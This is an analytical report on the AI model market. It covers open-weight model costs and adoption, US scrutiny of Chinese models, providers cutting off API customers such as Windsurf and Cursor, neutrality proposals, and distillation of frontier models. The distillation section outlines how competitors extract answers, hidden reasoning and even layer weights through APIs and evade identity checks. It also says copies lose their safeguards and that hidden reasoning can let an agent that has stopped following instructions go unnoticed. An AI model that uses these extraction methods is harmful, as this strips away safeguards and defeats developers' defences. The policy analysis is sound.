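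Prices per token can mislead because models use different numbers of tokens for the same work. AISI compared costs on hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, while DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. These figures favour the cheaper models somewhat because they exclude the tasks those models failed.

The lowest prices have since gone up. In August DeepSeek raised its peak-hour API prices for V4-Pro by 350%, according to Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), a Chinese article on how open-weight developers are trying to make money. If the whole increase applied to output tokens, their peak-hour price rose from $0.87 to about $3.90. Z.ai had raised its API prices by 83% earlier in the year, and usage still grew by 400%. Customers have some protection because anyone may host V4-Pro and charge less than DeepSeek.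 But DeepSeek can run its own model very cheaply, so other hosts may struggle to compete.

### Who uses open-weight models

Many companies use open and closed models side by side. In a developer survey that Mozilla published, half of those who used either kind used both, 29% used only open models and 21% used only closed ones. Open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach finished products. When Mozilla asked about difficulties with open models, 27% of developers mentioned computing costs and 26% mentioned security, privacy or legal compliance, while only 17% said the models were not good enough.

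Low prices are a large part of the appeal of downloadable models. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said in June that the company had halved its AI spending by moving more employees to Kimi and GLM models. The food-delivery company DoorDash uses Kimi for what its technology chief calls "lower-level work". The start-up Lindy has replaced Anthropic's models entirely with DeepSeek's, according to Fortune.

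Some users also want control. They can run an open model on private servers, adapt it to their work and keep using the same version for as long as it suits them. For a product that has to behave the same way next year, a fixed version may matter more than a few points on a benchmark.

Open-weight models appear to be heavily used. In August 2026, they made up eight of the ten busiest models on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many different models, and seven of those eight were Chinese. These figures don't represent the whole market, because a large company that mainly uses Claude can buy it directly from Anthropic or through Amazon. But they do show that many people who use open models still get them through an API, because of the same costs that lead small customers to rent any large model.

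In November 2026, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on their committees' seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One is an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Cursor based its Composer 2 model on a Moonshot model, which the public learned only when an outside developer recognised it.

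DoorDash told the committees that it had made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models, counting any family that cost at least $5,000 to run. The report also says that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading online library of open models. The highest-ranked American open model came tenth on the list the committees consulted, behind six Chinese ones. Amazon released Ergo eleven days after the report came out.

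The chairmen compare this to the spread of Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress later paid billions of dollars to remove from American networks. The comparison is only partly convincing. DoorDash said that replacing a model deep inside a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most of its other uses to another model almost immediately. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid a Chinese developer, and China can't switch off a model that runs on an American server. The chairmen are more convincing when they argue that the models are hard to trace, because companies can rename and modify a downloaded model and build it into products whose customers may not know it is there.

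### Will companies keep publishing weights?

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from a few Chinese companies, and the Chinese government wants them to spread. The House Homeland Security Committee says that China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and that state investors and subsidised computing help developers bear heavy losses. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes how wide use of the models can lead to improvements that attract more users. By March 2026, developers had built more than 100,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen. A company that stopped publishing its models would risk losing these users to a competitor.

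But these companies also want more of the money that others earn from their models. Huxiu explains that the $20 million threshold in Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 applies to a host's total revenue, including what it earns from other work. A large cloud company therefore needs a separate agreement with Moonshot as soon as it offers Kimi to customers, while a start-up that earns $19 million, all of it from selling access to models, can use Kimi freely. Moonshot has talked to Microsoft and others about taking up to 30% of the revenue they earn from its models.

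Alibaba has a similar rule for its largest model, Qwen3.8-Max, with a threshold of $50 million, but puts few conditions on a much smaller version. MiniMax loosened its terms, banning all commercial use of one model but allowing it for the next up to $20 million in revenue. Moonshot's rule exempts companies that use its models internally, and most small hosts fall below the thresholds. So the new terms mainly affect the price of hosted access, because a large host that pays Moonshot 30% will probably pass some of that on to its customers.

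Z.ai has been among the most permissive developers. It released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell the model. The model card, as quoted on SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*, states "no regional limits". Huxiu reports that the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has the same licence. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Two weeks makes little difference to the lag behind the best hosted models. If later models are more dangerous, though, Z.ai may wait longer or not publish the weights.

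The Chinese government could also make that decision for it. The House chairmen say Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Such a rule would not affect the copies that companies already have, but those copies would fall further behind. Ergo would then be the strongest new open model that Raschka lists.

American companies might fill part of the gap. Amazon loses less by giving Ergo away because it can earn money by renting out the computers people run it on. Meta's policy is harder to predict. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta calls Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model to date. Meta's Alexandr Wang said the company kept the more advanced Muse Wonder closed for security and performance reasons, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model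 Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026). Patience expects the free model to be good enough for many of the customers Meta needs for its paid one. If he is right, Meta will have a reason to release less, or to wait until each model is older before releasing it.

Washington has made more progress towards replacing Chinese open models than towards restricting open models in general. Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, wrote in September that the capital had "debated a ban and declined it". The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that Congress advanced a bill that month to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The House chairmen want a national programme to build American open-weight models. They would also bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and the riskiest uses in critical infrastructure,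 with a few exceptions. Under those rules, Airbnb could presumably still use Qwen for customer support.

The case for tighter rules is that nobody can recall published weights or stop people from removing their safeguards. According to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive has written that open models "potentially present a higher risk", though he thinks all powerful models should undergo safety tests. His company would also gain from having fewer free competitors. Clem Delangue, who runs the model library Hugging Face, has the opposite interest. He points out that defenders need strong open models too, and his company used GLM-5.2 to protect itself during a security breach. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* replies that a hospital can't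 change its methods in a week, as attackers can.

The same article says the White House's voluntary safety reviews cover some closed models but reportedly not open ones. The reviews would be easiest to extend to Amazon and Meta, which are American companies. The government has much less influence over Moonshot and Z.ai, so strict rules for everyone could leave American customers even more dependent on Chinese models.

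## What power does a provider have over the businesses that depend on its API?

A provider, which may also sell a competing product, can raise a customer's prices, slow its requests, retire the model it relies on or refuse to serve it. The damage depends mostly on how quickly the customer can move to another model. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor, a programming tool. Cursor had almost eleven weeks to prepare and, by its own count, used OpenAI's models for only about 5% of its traffic. A year earlier, Anthropic gave Windsurf, a similar tool, five days' notice.

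### Market shares

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google receive almost 90% of what businesses spend on language models, but surveys differ on which receives the most. Of two venture capital firms, Menlo Ventures (2025) put Anthropic first at the end of 2025, while a16z put OpenAI first, with about 56% of spending.

| Estimate | Measure | Who answered | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
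| Menlo Ventures, mid-2025 | Usage in finished products | 150 technical decision-makers | 32% | 25% | 20% |
| Menlo Ventures, December 2025 | API spending, weighted by customer size | About 500 US executives | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| a16z, forecast for 2026 | Spending on models | 100 technology chiefs at very large companies | 18% | 53% | 18% |

Menlo changed its measure from usage to spending between its two surveys, so the rise from 32% to 40% doesn't show how much Anthropic grew in those months. Each firm also ranked a company it has invested in at the top, Menlo with Anthropic (TechBriefly, 2025) and a16z with OpenAI (The Decoder). Their samples differ too, since a16z surveyed only companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Both firms' latest figures date from about the end of 2025, and Anthropic has grown quickly since, so its share is probably larger now.

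Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue figures aren't directly comparable. When a customer buys $1 of tokens through a cloud partner, Anthropic counts the whole dollar as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of about 20 cents, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

### Clouds, chipmakers and developers

Model developers depend on their own suppliers, which are often also their investors and competitors. *AI Neutrality*, a Vanderbilt University paper (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia as investors in Anthropic, and Microsoft and Nvidia as investors in OpenAI. According to the blogger eido-askayo (2026), in *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift*, Amazon put $5 billion into Anthropic's 2026 funding round and agreed to supply up to 5 gigawatts of new computing capacity.

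A supplier in this position can choose whom to serve first. Ramzanali and Rajan cite an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition regulator, which found that a cloud company had given a start-up lower priority for its best chips to serve a large model developer it had partnered with.

According to Cape Fear Advisors, although Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two groups of data centres, either company can cancel the contract on 90 days' notice. SpaceX merged with Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026 and now develops the Grok models, which compete with Claude.

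Nvidia has a different worry, because the three big cloud companies that buy its chips also design their own chips. It has committed $26 billion over five years to open-weight models, which Tunguz interprets as an attempt to keep its customers from controlling all access to good models.

### What a provider can do to its customers

Price matters most to companies that charge their users a monthly fee and pay for models by the token. Palazzolo reports in *The Power of Defaults* that Cursor and similar companies suffered because OpenAI and Anthropic mostly kept model prices steady instead of cutting them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond* that when Cursor raised its prices in 2026, some business customers moved to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Others left both for free agent software that cut their bills by as much as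 97%.

Rate limits can delay a customer's access to a new model. Cursor explained in a thread on its forum, *Cursor being shown on OpenAI's DevDay*, that it couldn't yet offer OpenAI's new "turbo" model because its rate limits on the public API were too low for its traffic. It was waiting for OpenAI to make the model available on reserved capacity. A provider could also deliberately slow a customer's requests, which would be hard to prove because responses also take longer when servers are busy.

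Providers retire old models, which eventually affects every customer. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised versions, but previews may get only two weeks. OpenAI can move faster for safety or legal reasons. In June 2026 it announced that the first version of GPT-5, released in August 2025, would shut down on December 11, so a company that adopted it at launch had 16 months before it needed a replacement. The newer model may be better in general but still make mistakes on a particular company's contracts, so the company has to repeat its tests.

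People who use a model through another company's product can lose it before the model's developer shuts it down. GitHub (2026) gave users of its Copilot programming assistant five weeks' notice that it would remove GPT-5 on February 17, almost ten months before OpenAI's shutdown date.

OpenAI retires features as well as models. It gave a year's notice that its Assistants API, which many developers had used to build chatbots, would close in August 2026. It stopped accepting new customers for self-service fine-tuning in May 2026, and existing customers can't train new versions after January 6, 2027. Their fine-tuned models will work only until OpenAI retires the underlying models, and they can't take the weights elsewhere. Some may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep an old model running.

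### Why a provider might favour its own product

Cursor buys models from Anthropic, which competes for its users with Claude Code. By February 2026, Claude Code was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year, and an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called it the biggest driver of Anthropic's growth.

Suppose a programmer uses $100 of Claude tokens a month at API prices. Cursor has to pay Anthropic $100 for those tokens, which cost Anthropic about $15 if its 85% margin applies. Anthropic could charge the programmer $50 for Claude Code and make a profit, while Cursor would lose $50 by matching that price. Anthropic could gain this advantage without refusing service or raising anyone's prices.

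Anthropic's subscribers pay a flat fee to use Claude in the company's own apps. Some connected their subscriptions to other companies' agent programs, which could be much cheaper than using the API. In January 2026, Anthropic cracked down on what VentureBeat, cited by Ramzanali and Rajan, called "unauthorized" use through third-party harnesses, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task. Anthropic had a reasonable case, because an agent that runs all day can cost more to serve than a flat fee brings in. Still, the restriction means that heavy users can get Claude at a flat rate in Claude Code but must pay by the token in a competitor's program.

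Providers have good technical reasons to combine their models with their own tools. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) points out that OpenAI can train future models to work well with Codex, its programming agent, and Anthropic can do the same with Claude Code. Users may get a better product even though companies that make independent tools find it harder to compete.

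A provider may also favour businesses it has invested in. OpenAI's start-up fund led Cursor's first $8 million funding round in 2023 and has invested in Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers. Ramzanali and Rajan argue that OpenAI now has a reason to treat Harvey better than other legal start-ups, though they give no evidence that it has done so.

Providers also depend on the businesses that use their APIs. The developer of a popular application chooses which model its users see first, and Palazzolo describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google courting app developers for that default position. This gives those developers bargaining power that a small start-up lacks.

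### Anthropic and Windsurf

By April 2025, Windsurf was earning at a rate of $100 million a year from a programming tool that used a version of Claude by default. OpenAI began talks to buy Windsurf for $3 billion, and the press reported in early May that the two companies had reached a deal. Less than a month later, before either of them had announced the deal, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would lose direct access to several Claude models within five days. Windsurf made this public on June 3.

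An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships". Two days later, when asked about the decision at a conference, co-founder Jared Kaplan gave a plainer reason: "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." Both explanations could be true, since Anthropic was short of computing power and had little reason to use it to serve a competitor. Ramzanali and Rajan add that Anthropic also stood to gain from a weaker Windsurf because it had just begun to sell Claude Code.

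Some frustrated users left for other tools. The planned sale to OpenAI, which had led Anthropic to impose the ban, then fell through, partly because Windsurf worried about what OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft would mean for its product. Google paid $2.4 billion in a deal that brought it Windsurf's chief executive and other key staff, and the start-up Cognition bought the rest of the company. By November 2025, Windsurf again offered Claude among more than 20 models.

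Anthropic also revoked OpenAI's own access to Claude in August 2025 over a breach of Anthropic's terms, according to Beam AI. In January 2026 it restricted xAI's use of Claude through Cursor, which went further than the Windsurf decision because xAI was Cursor's customer.

### OpenAI and Cursor

On January 5, 2026, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, called what employees later described as an emergency meeting and told staff that the company had to train its own models because it could no longer rely entirely on Claude, according to Sina's *4个MIT的00后，两年干出全球最火AI编程工具，600亿美元卖给了SpaceX* (2026). SpaceX tentatively agreed to merge with Cursor's parent company in late April, Fortune (2026) reports, and the two signed a $60 billion all-stock deal in June. The sale closed on August 14.

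Two weeks later, on August 28, OpenAI notified SpaceX that it would end its contract to supply Cursor. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* gives November 12 as the "proposed shutoff date" and says this was the longest notice the contract allowed. The custom agreement let OpenAI cancel for a limited time after Cursor changed owners. OpenAI also decided not to supply Cursor with any new models before the shutoff, including Astra, which it was about to release. These announcements show what OpenAI planned but do not confirm that the shutoff happened on time.

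OpenAI's stated reason was that it couldn't trust SpaceX to respect its terms. It accused Twitter, which SpaceX now owns, of breaking a contract after Musk bought it. It also pointed out that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms by using the outputs of OpenAI's models to train its own. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of anything.

Gear Live's *OpenAI Is Pulling Its Models Out of Cursor* (2026) reports that Truell replied that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure for our business". Musk said he couldn't care less. The figure of about 5% of traffic also came from Truell, who had good reason to give a low one.

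Developers could still enter their own OpenAI API key in Cursor and pay OpenAI directly, but they would lose the single bill and Cursor's automatic choice of model. Cursor's autocomplete was unaffected because it runs on Cursor's own models. IDC argues that separate keys would make it easier for OpenAI to see who was using its models and enforce its terms.

OpenAI's concern about copying was reasonable, given what Musk had admitted, but the decision also removed one of the best alternatives to Codex. Because it served both purposes, readers can't tell from OpenAI's statement which mattered more.

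Anthropic made the opposite choice within hours. Its co-founder Tom Brown called Cursor a reliable partner and promised more computing power for Claude models on Cursor. This was a marked change from January, when Anthropic restricted xAI. IDC suggests that Anthropic wanted to protect the computing power it gets from SpaceX, which is plausible because SpaceX could end the contract on 90 days' notice. If so, Cursor kept Claude partly because its new owner had something Anthropic needed, whereas Windsurf had nothing comparable to offer.

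The 5% figure shows that Cursor could manage without OpenAI, but it is little evidence of whether it could do without Anthropic, the supplier Truell was worried about in January. IDC expects the loss of OpenAI's models to make Cursor more dependent on Claude.

### The cost of switching

The company that summarises contracts could change models fairly easily. It would have to rewrite its instructions, adjust the code that sends requests and check the new model's summaries. Running 1,000 test contracts at six cents each would cost $60, so most of the expense would be paying people to read the summaries.

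An agent in the middle of a long task is harder to move to another provider. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't show customers the raw text of a model's reasoning. *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*, an article from the software company Mozilla.ai, describes two ways OpenAI carries that reasoning from one request to the next. OpenAI can store it on its servers and have the customer's program send only a reference number, or the program can keep an encrypted copy and send it back with the next request. Either way, the customer can't read the reasoning and another company's model can't use it. When a conversation grows too long, OpenAI makes a shortened version and encrypts that too.

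Keeping this material can greatly improve a model's performance. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether models can work out unfamiliar games, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI preserved the reasoning and automatically shortened long conversations. The model also used a sixth as many output tokens.

A customer who switches loses the progress on unfinished tasks, but may regain those 25 points if the new provider stores its own model's reasoning in the same way. The new model can pick up an unfinished task from a plain-text summary of the conclusions, but it has to work out the rest again. A company with time to plan can let old tasks finish and send new ones elsewhere, but one that loses access in five days may not be able to.

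Memory that persists between sessions is a bigger problem. If a provider stores facts about a company's clients over several months, the company may have no easy way to inspect, correct or export those facts. Mozilla.ai's advice to keep an independent record is sensible, though it sells software that helps companies avoid dependence on a provider and so has an interest in stressing the danger.

The cost therefore depends heavily on how deeply a model is built into a product, as DoorDash told Congress about its Chinese models.

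### A neutrality rule for AI models

In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (2026), Asad Ramzanali and Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argue that the law should stop providers such as Anthropic from cutting off or slowing down a customer for competing with them. They overstate the amount paid for access to models in 2025, putting it at $37 billion. That was Menlo's estimate of all business spending on generative AI, and AIgazine reports that $19 billion of it went to applications. The mistake doesn't affect their main argument.

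Their model is network neutrality, the principle that an internet provider should carry all lawful traffic on equal terms. English courts have applied the same legal idea to innkeepers since at least the fourteenth century, requiring them to serve travellers without discrimination. American law later placed similar duties on railways and telephone companies.

Ramzanali and Rajan have drafted a statute that would forbid "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among "similarly situated" customers in price, speed, rate limits, reliability and access to new versions. The provider's own applications and the companies it has invested in would count as customers. A provider could still sell faster service at a higher price if it offered the same terms to everyone.

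The draft would also bar a provider from giving its affiliates priority when computing power is scarce, charging customers for switching, or using private information about a customer's business to compete with it. The provider would have to publish its prices, its rules on priority and its policies for refusing service. The draft exempts customers controlled by foreign adversaries or subject to sanctions, and is meant to leave providers free to act against fraud and security threats.

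Parts of the draft need more work. It forbids bundling a model with any product "not required" to provide it, which could rule out an ordinary subscription that includes both a chatbot and a programming agent. The fraud exemption is also badly worded. Read literally, it excuses providers from protecting against fraud, but it is presumably meant to let them refuse customers in order to prevent fraud.

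Ramzanali and Rajan say their draft rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. That depends on whether a company about to be bought by OpenAI is "similarly situated" to an independent one, and the draft doesn't define the term. The Cursor case is even harder because the draft has no clear exemption for a customer whose owner has admitted breaking the provider's terms. OpenAI might have had to supply Astra to SpaceX and sue if SpaceX copied it.

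Congress could pass such a law, or the FTC could try to write a similar rule under its existing powers, though that rule would probably be challenged in court. Europe's Digital Markets Act already forbids large platforms from favouring their own products, but the European Commission recently decided not to extend it to generative AI. The EU's rules on switching cloud providers don't help businesses that a provider drops, because they only protect customers who choose to leave (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*).

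### Does competition already protect customers?

Opponents of a neutrality rule can argue that a provider that treats its customers badly risks losing them, because customers have moved quickly between providers. By Menlo's estimates, OpenAI's share of business use fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% of spending in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. Many large companies also use several models at once, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*.

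Ramzanali and Rajan reply that the market may produce a "serial monopoly", in which each new leader can exploit its position for a few months before another overtakes it. That can be long enough to ruin a start-up. Anthropic's 85% margin also suggests that many customers don't regard the alternatives as equally good. But a company that doesn't need the best model has plenty of competent ones to choose from.

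Software that can send each request to any of several models makes switching easier, and it is the main reason Cursor was little affected by OpenAI's decision. But businesses that use such software still depend on providers to some extent. Kilo, which sells a programming tool of this kind, acknowledges that providers can still change their terms or restrict its access. A provider can cut off such a company like any other customer, and the company's users may then all lose the same model at once.

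Open-weight models offer stronger protection against price increases. According to Tunguz, Cursor built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and sold it for one-eighth the price of the leading models, with nearly the same quality. If Anthropic raised its prices far enough, more companies would build on open models. Open models are usually some months behind, so they are less help to a company that loses access to the best model while its competitors keep it. Their licences are also becoming stricter. Tunguz reports that Z.ai now requires hosts with more than $10 billion in annual revenue to pass a security review before they sell access to its flagship model, GLM-5.3.

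The best argument against a broad duty to serve is that providers often have good reasons to refuse. Computing power is limited, some customers are criminals, and a competitor may be buying access to copy the model. Regulators would have to distinguish these reasons from excuses, and in both the Windsurf and Cursor cases the provider had a plausible reason that also suited its business.

A required notice period would avoid much of that difficulty. The Vanderbilt draft doesn't include one. If Anthropic had been required to give Windsurf the 76 days' notice that OpenAI gave Cursor, Windsurf could have tested replacements and moved its users gradually, whatever Anthropic's motive was. The law would need an exception for customers caught copying a model or committing crimes. A notice period wouldn't stop a provider from undercutting its customers with its own product, which is probably the more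 common danger for a company like Cursor.

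## Can competitors copy a model by buying access to it?

Competitors can copy some of a model's abilities through its API, but they don't get the model itself. They collect its answers and train their own model on them, a method called distillation. Anthropic says Chinese developers have done this to Claude, in one case with more than 150 million exchanges in three months. It is unclear how much of the developers' progress came from those exchanges.

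### What the student learns from the teacher

In distillation, a student model is trained on answers from a teacher model. The student is usually already a working language model. It predicts the teacher's answer one token at a time, and the training program adjusts its weights to make the teacher's choice more likely. The penalty for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the student assigned to it, so a token assigned 10% has a penalty of 2.3 and one assigned 50% has a penalty of 0.7. Over many answers, the student learns facts as well as the teacher's working habits, such as testing a program before handing it over.

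Anthropic and OpenAI distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and they can use more information to do so than a customer can. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, explains that a developer with full access can also train the smaller model on the larger one's internal activity or on the probabilities it gave to other possible tokens. An API customer usually sees only the tokens the larger model produced.

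Answers that include the model's reasoning are more useful for training a student model to copy it. Suppose a model is asked for the last day to give notice under a contract that ends on March 31 and requires 60 days' notice. The final answer, January 30, is only a few tokens long and teaches the student little. The reasoning counts back 31 days to February 28, another 28 to January 31 and one more to January 30, which is a method the student can use for other dates. In OpenAI's tests on coding and defensive security tasks, students trained on a model's exact reasoning did better than students trained on summaries of it, according to O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*.

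A distiller can also use the teacher model to grade answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria. A developer can use such grades to reward the student model's better answers, so that it learns from its own attempts as well as from imitating the teacher.

A student model trained by distillation keeps its own design and weights rather than acquiring the teacher's, and its developer still has to pay for its original training and for chips to run it. Using a different method, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2024 that API queries could directly reveal the weights of one layer of some OpenAI and Google models. Both companies changed their APIs in response.

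A model trained on another model's answers doesn't reliably inherit its safeguards. The provider's classifiers run separately from the original model, so the copy can't learn them from ordinary answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the copy can also gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even if the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects, because better general reasoning improves those abilities too.

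### The accusations

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, in February and September 2026.

| Developer | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Up to February 2026 | Over 13 million | Part of about 24,000 for the first three developers |
| Moonshot AI | Up to February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds |
| DeepSeek | Up to February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Part of the same 24,000 |
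| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |

Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in a letter to US lawmakers in June. Lawfare reports that the letter cited 28.8 million exchanges and more than 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. Those dates overlap with the period in the table, so the two totals can't be added.

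Many of these exchanges had uses other than as training examples. Z.ai used most of its requests to clean up material it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers. Over ten days, almost 300,000 requests reached Claude from people who thought they were using Kimi, and some contained passwords and other confidential material. If this is right, those customers were sending data to Anthropic without knowing it.

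The answers were cheap compared with the research behind them. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens each, the output would have cost about $3.8 million at Opus 4.5's price of $25 per million tokens. Long inputs could make the total several times higher, but Anthropic spent billions on research computing in the first half of 2026. Anthropic also says that distillers often paid with stolen cards.

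OpenAI made a similar accusation on September 30. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation, first seen in early July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI says the operators did not break its encryption or reach stored conversations. It linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence, as Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. Google has also said that Chinese companies were harvesting its technology in coordinated campaigns, according to Lawfare.

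Few of the accused companies have answered in detail. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* in February, and Alibaba had not responded to the state-run *Global Times* by June 25. The *Global Times* report, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime. He called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic has since also accused SenseTime of training on conversations with Claude bought from data vendors. The Chinese government says China's AI industry progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

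*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied in July after White House officials said the company had distilled Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. He joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15. But Anthropic had first released Fable on June 9, about five weeks before K3. That is too short to train a model of K3's size from scratch, though it could be long enough to add Fable's answers in the last stage of training.

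### How much of the progress comes from copying?

The US government makes the strongest claim. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, calls distillation the "critical core" of model development at six Chinese companies. It also says DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the value of the distilled data.

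Some of the advisory's details are hard to accept as written. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but both came out after that period. They can't have contributed to the R1 released in January 2025, though they might have helped with later versions of V3. The advisory also says that Moonshot extracted significant data from Fable 5 for Kimi K3. But Anthropic's September report says Moonshot's traffic went mostly to Opus, and the attempt on Fable that it describes was by Z.ai. The agencies may have evidence that Anthropic doesn't, but they haven't published it.

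Some support for the accusations comes from outside the companies and the government. In August, eight researchers from seven institutions published findings suggesting that Moonshot had a way to obtain hidden reasoning from American models, according to The Stack's *Stolen valor*. The findings also implicated Z.ai's GLM-5.2. They make copying more plausible but don't measure how much it helped, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that none of the public disclosures measure this.

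The amount of data is only a rough guide to how much distillation contributed. At 1,000 tokens each, Moonshot's 23 million exchanges would total 23 billion tokens, while large models first learn from trillions of tokens of general text. Distilled answers therefore can't have supplied most of what Kimi knows. But developers use far less data in the later stages of training, where a model learns to reason at length and act as an agent, the abilities Anthropic says the distillers were after.

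Weak evidence suggests that a developer's own research matters a good deal. From May to July, Alibaba had more than six times as many exchanges with Claude as Moonshot did, yet Moonshot had the strongest open-weight model in November. If access to Claude mattered most, Alibaba's model should have been better, although both companies may also have learned from other models. Several of the experts Shen cites also pointed to technical innovations in Kimi K3.

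*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, presents distillation as one of several responses to China's shortage of computing power, alongside smuggling chips and renting hardware abroad. Anthropic argues that distillation makes American limits on chip exports look less effective than they are. The argument suits Anthropic, which has long supported those limits, but it is reasonable. If Chinese models owe much of their quality to distilling Claude, that quality is poor evidence of what Chinese developers could do with their own chips alone.

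A controlled experiment could separate these explanations. A developer would train two copies of the same base model with equal computing power, one on a teacher's answers and the other on data it produced itself, then compare them on private tests. Moonshot could do this for Kimi but has little reason to publish the result. Outsiders could run a smaller version on an older open-weight model. Anthropic says its research found significant gains in coding, reasoning and agent work from fewer exchanges than the distillers collected. Independent researchers could check this if Anthropic released the data.

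The new defences may provide another test of how much Chinese models depend on stolen reasoning. OpenAI reports that attempts to extract hidden reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O'Shei. If this holds up outside OpenAI's own tests and other developers do as well, Chinese models that depend on stolen reasoning should fall further behind over the next year. If the lag stays the same, Chinese developers' own research probably accounts for most of their progress. A change in the supply of chips would make the result harder to interpret.

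### What the defences cost honest customers

Hiding a model's reasoning makes its answers less useful for training other models, but it also removes something customers pay for. O'Shei argues that the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions often appears in its reasoning, so hiding the reasoning lets a faulty process run for longer. Programmers who want to correct an agent's instructions halfway through a task may also have to start again. OpenAI's API discards hidden reasoning when a customer edits an earlier message, and from Fable 5.1 onwards Anthropic stops new API accounts from changing the instructions, tools or messages that come before hidden reasoning.

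Identity checks cause delays and require people to hand over personal documents. Anthropic can require these checks for accounts that show signs of abuse, and it bans accounts that don't pass. It has also tightened verification for students, security researchers and start-ups, because distillers often posed as them. A slow approval may matter more to these groups than to a large bank with an account manager.

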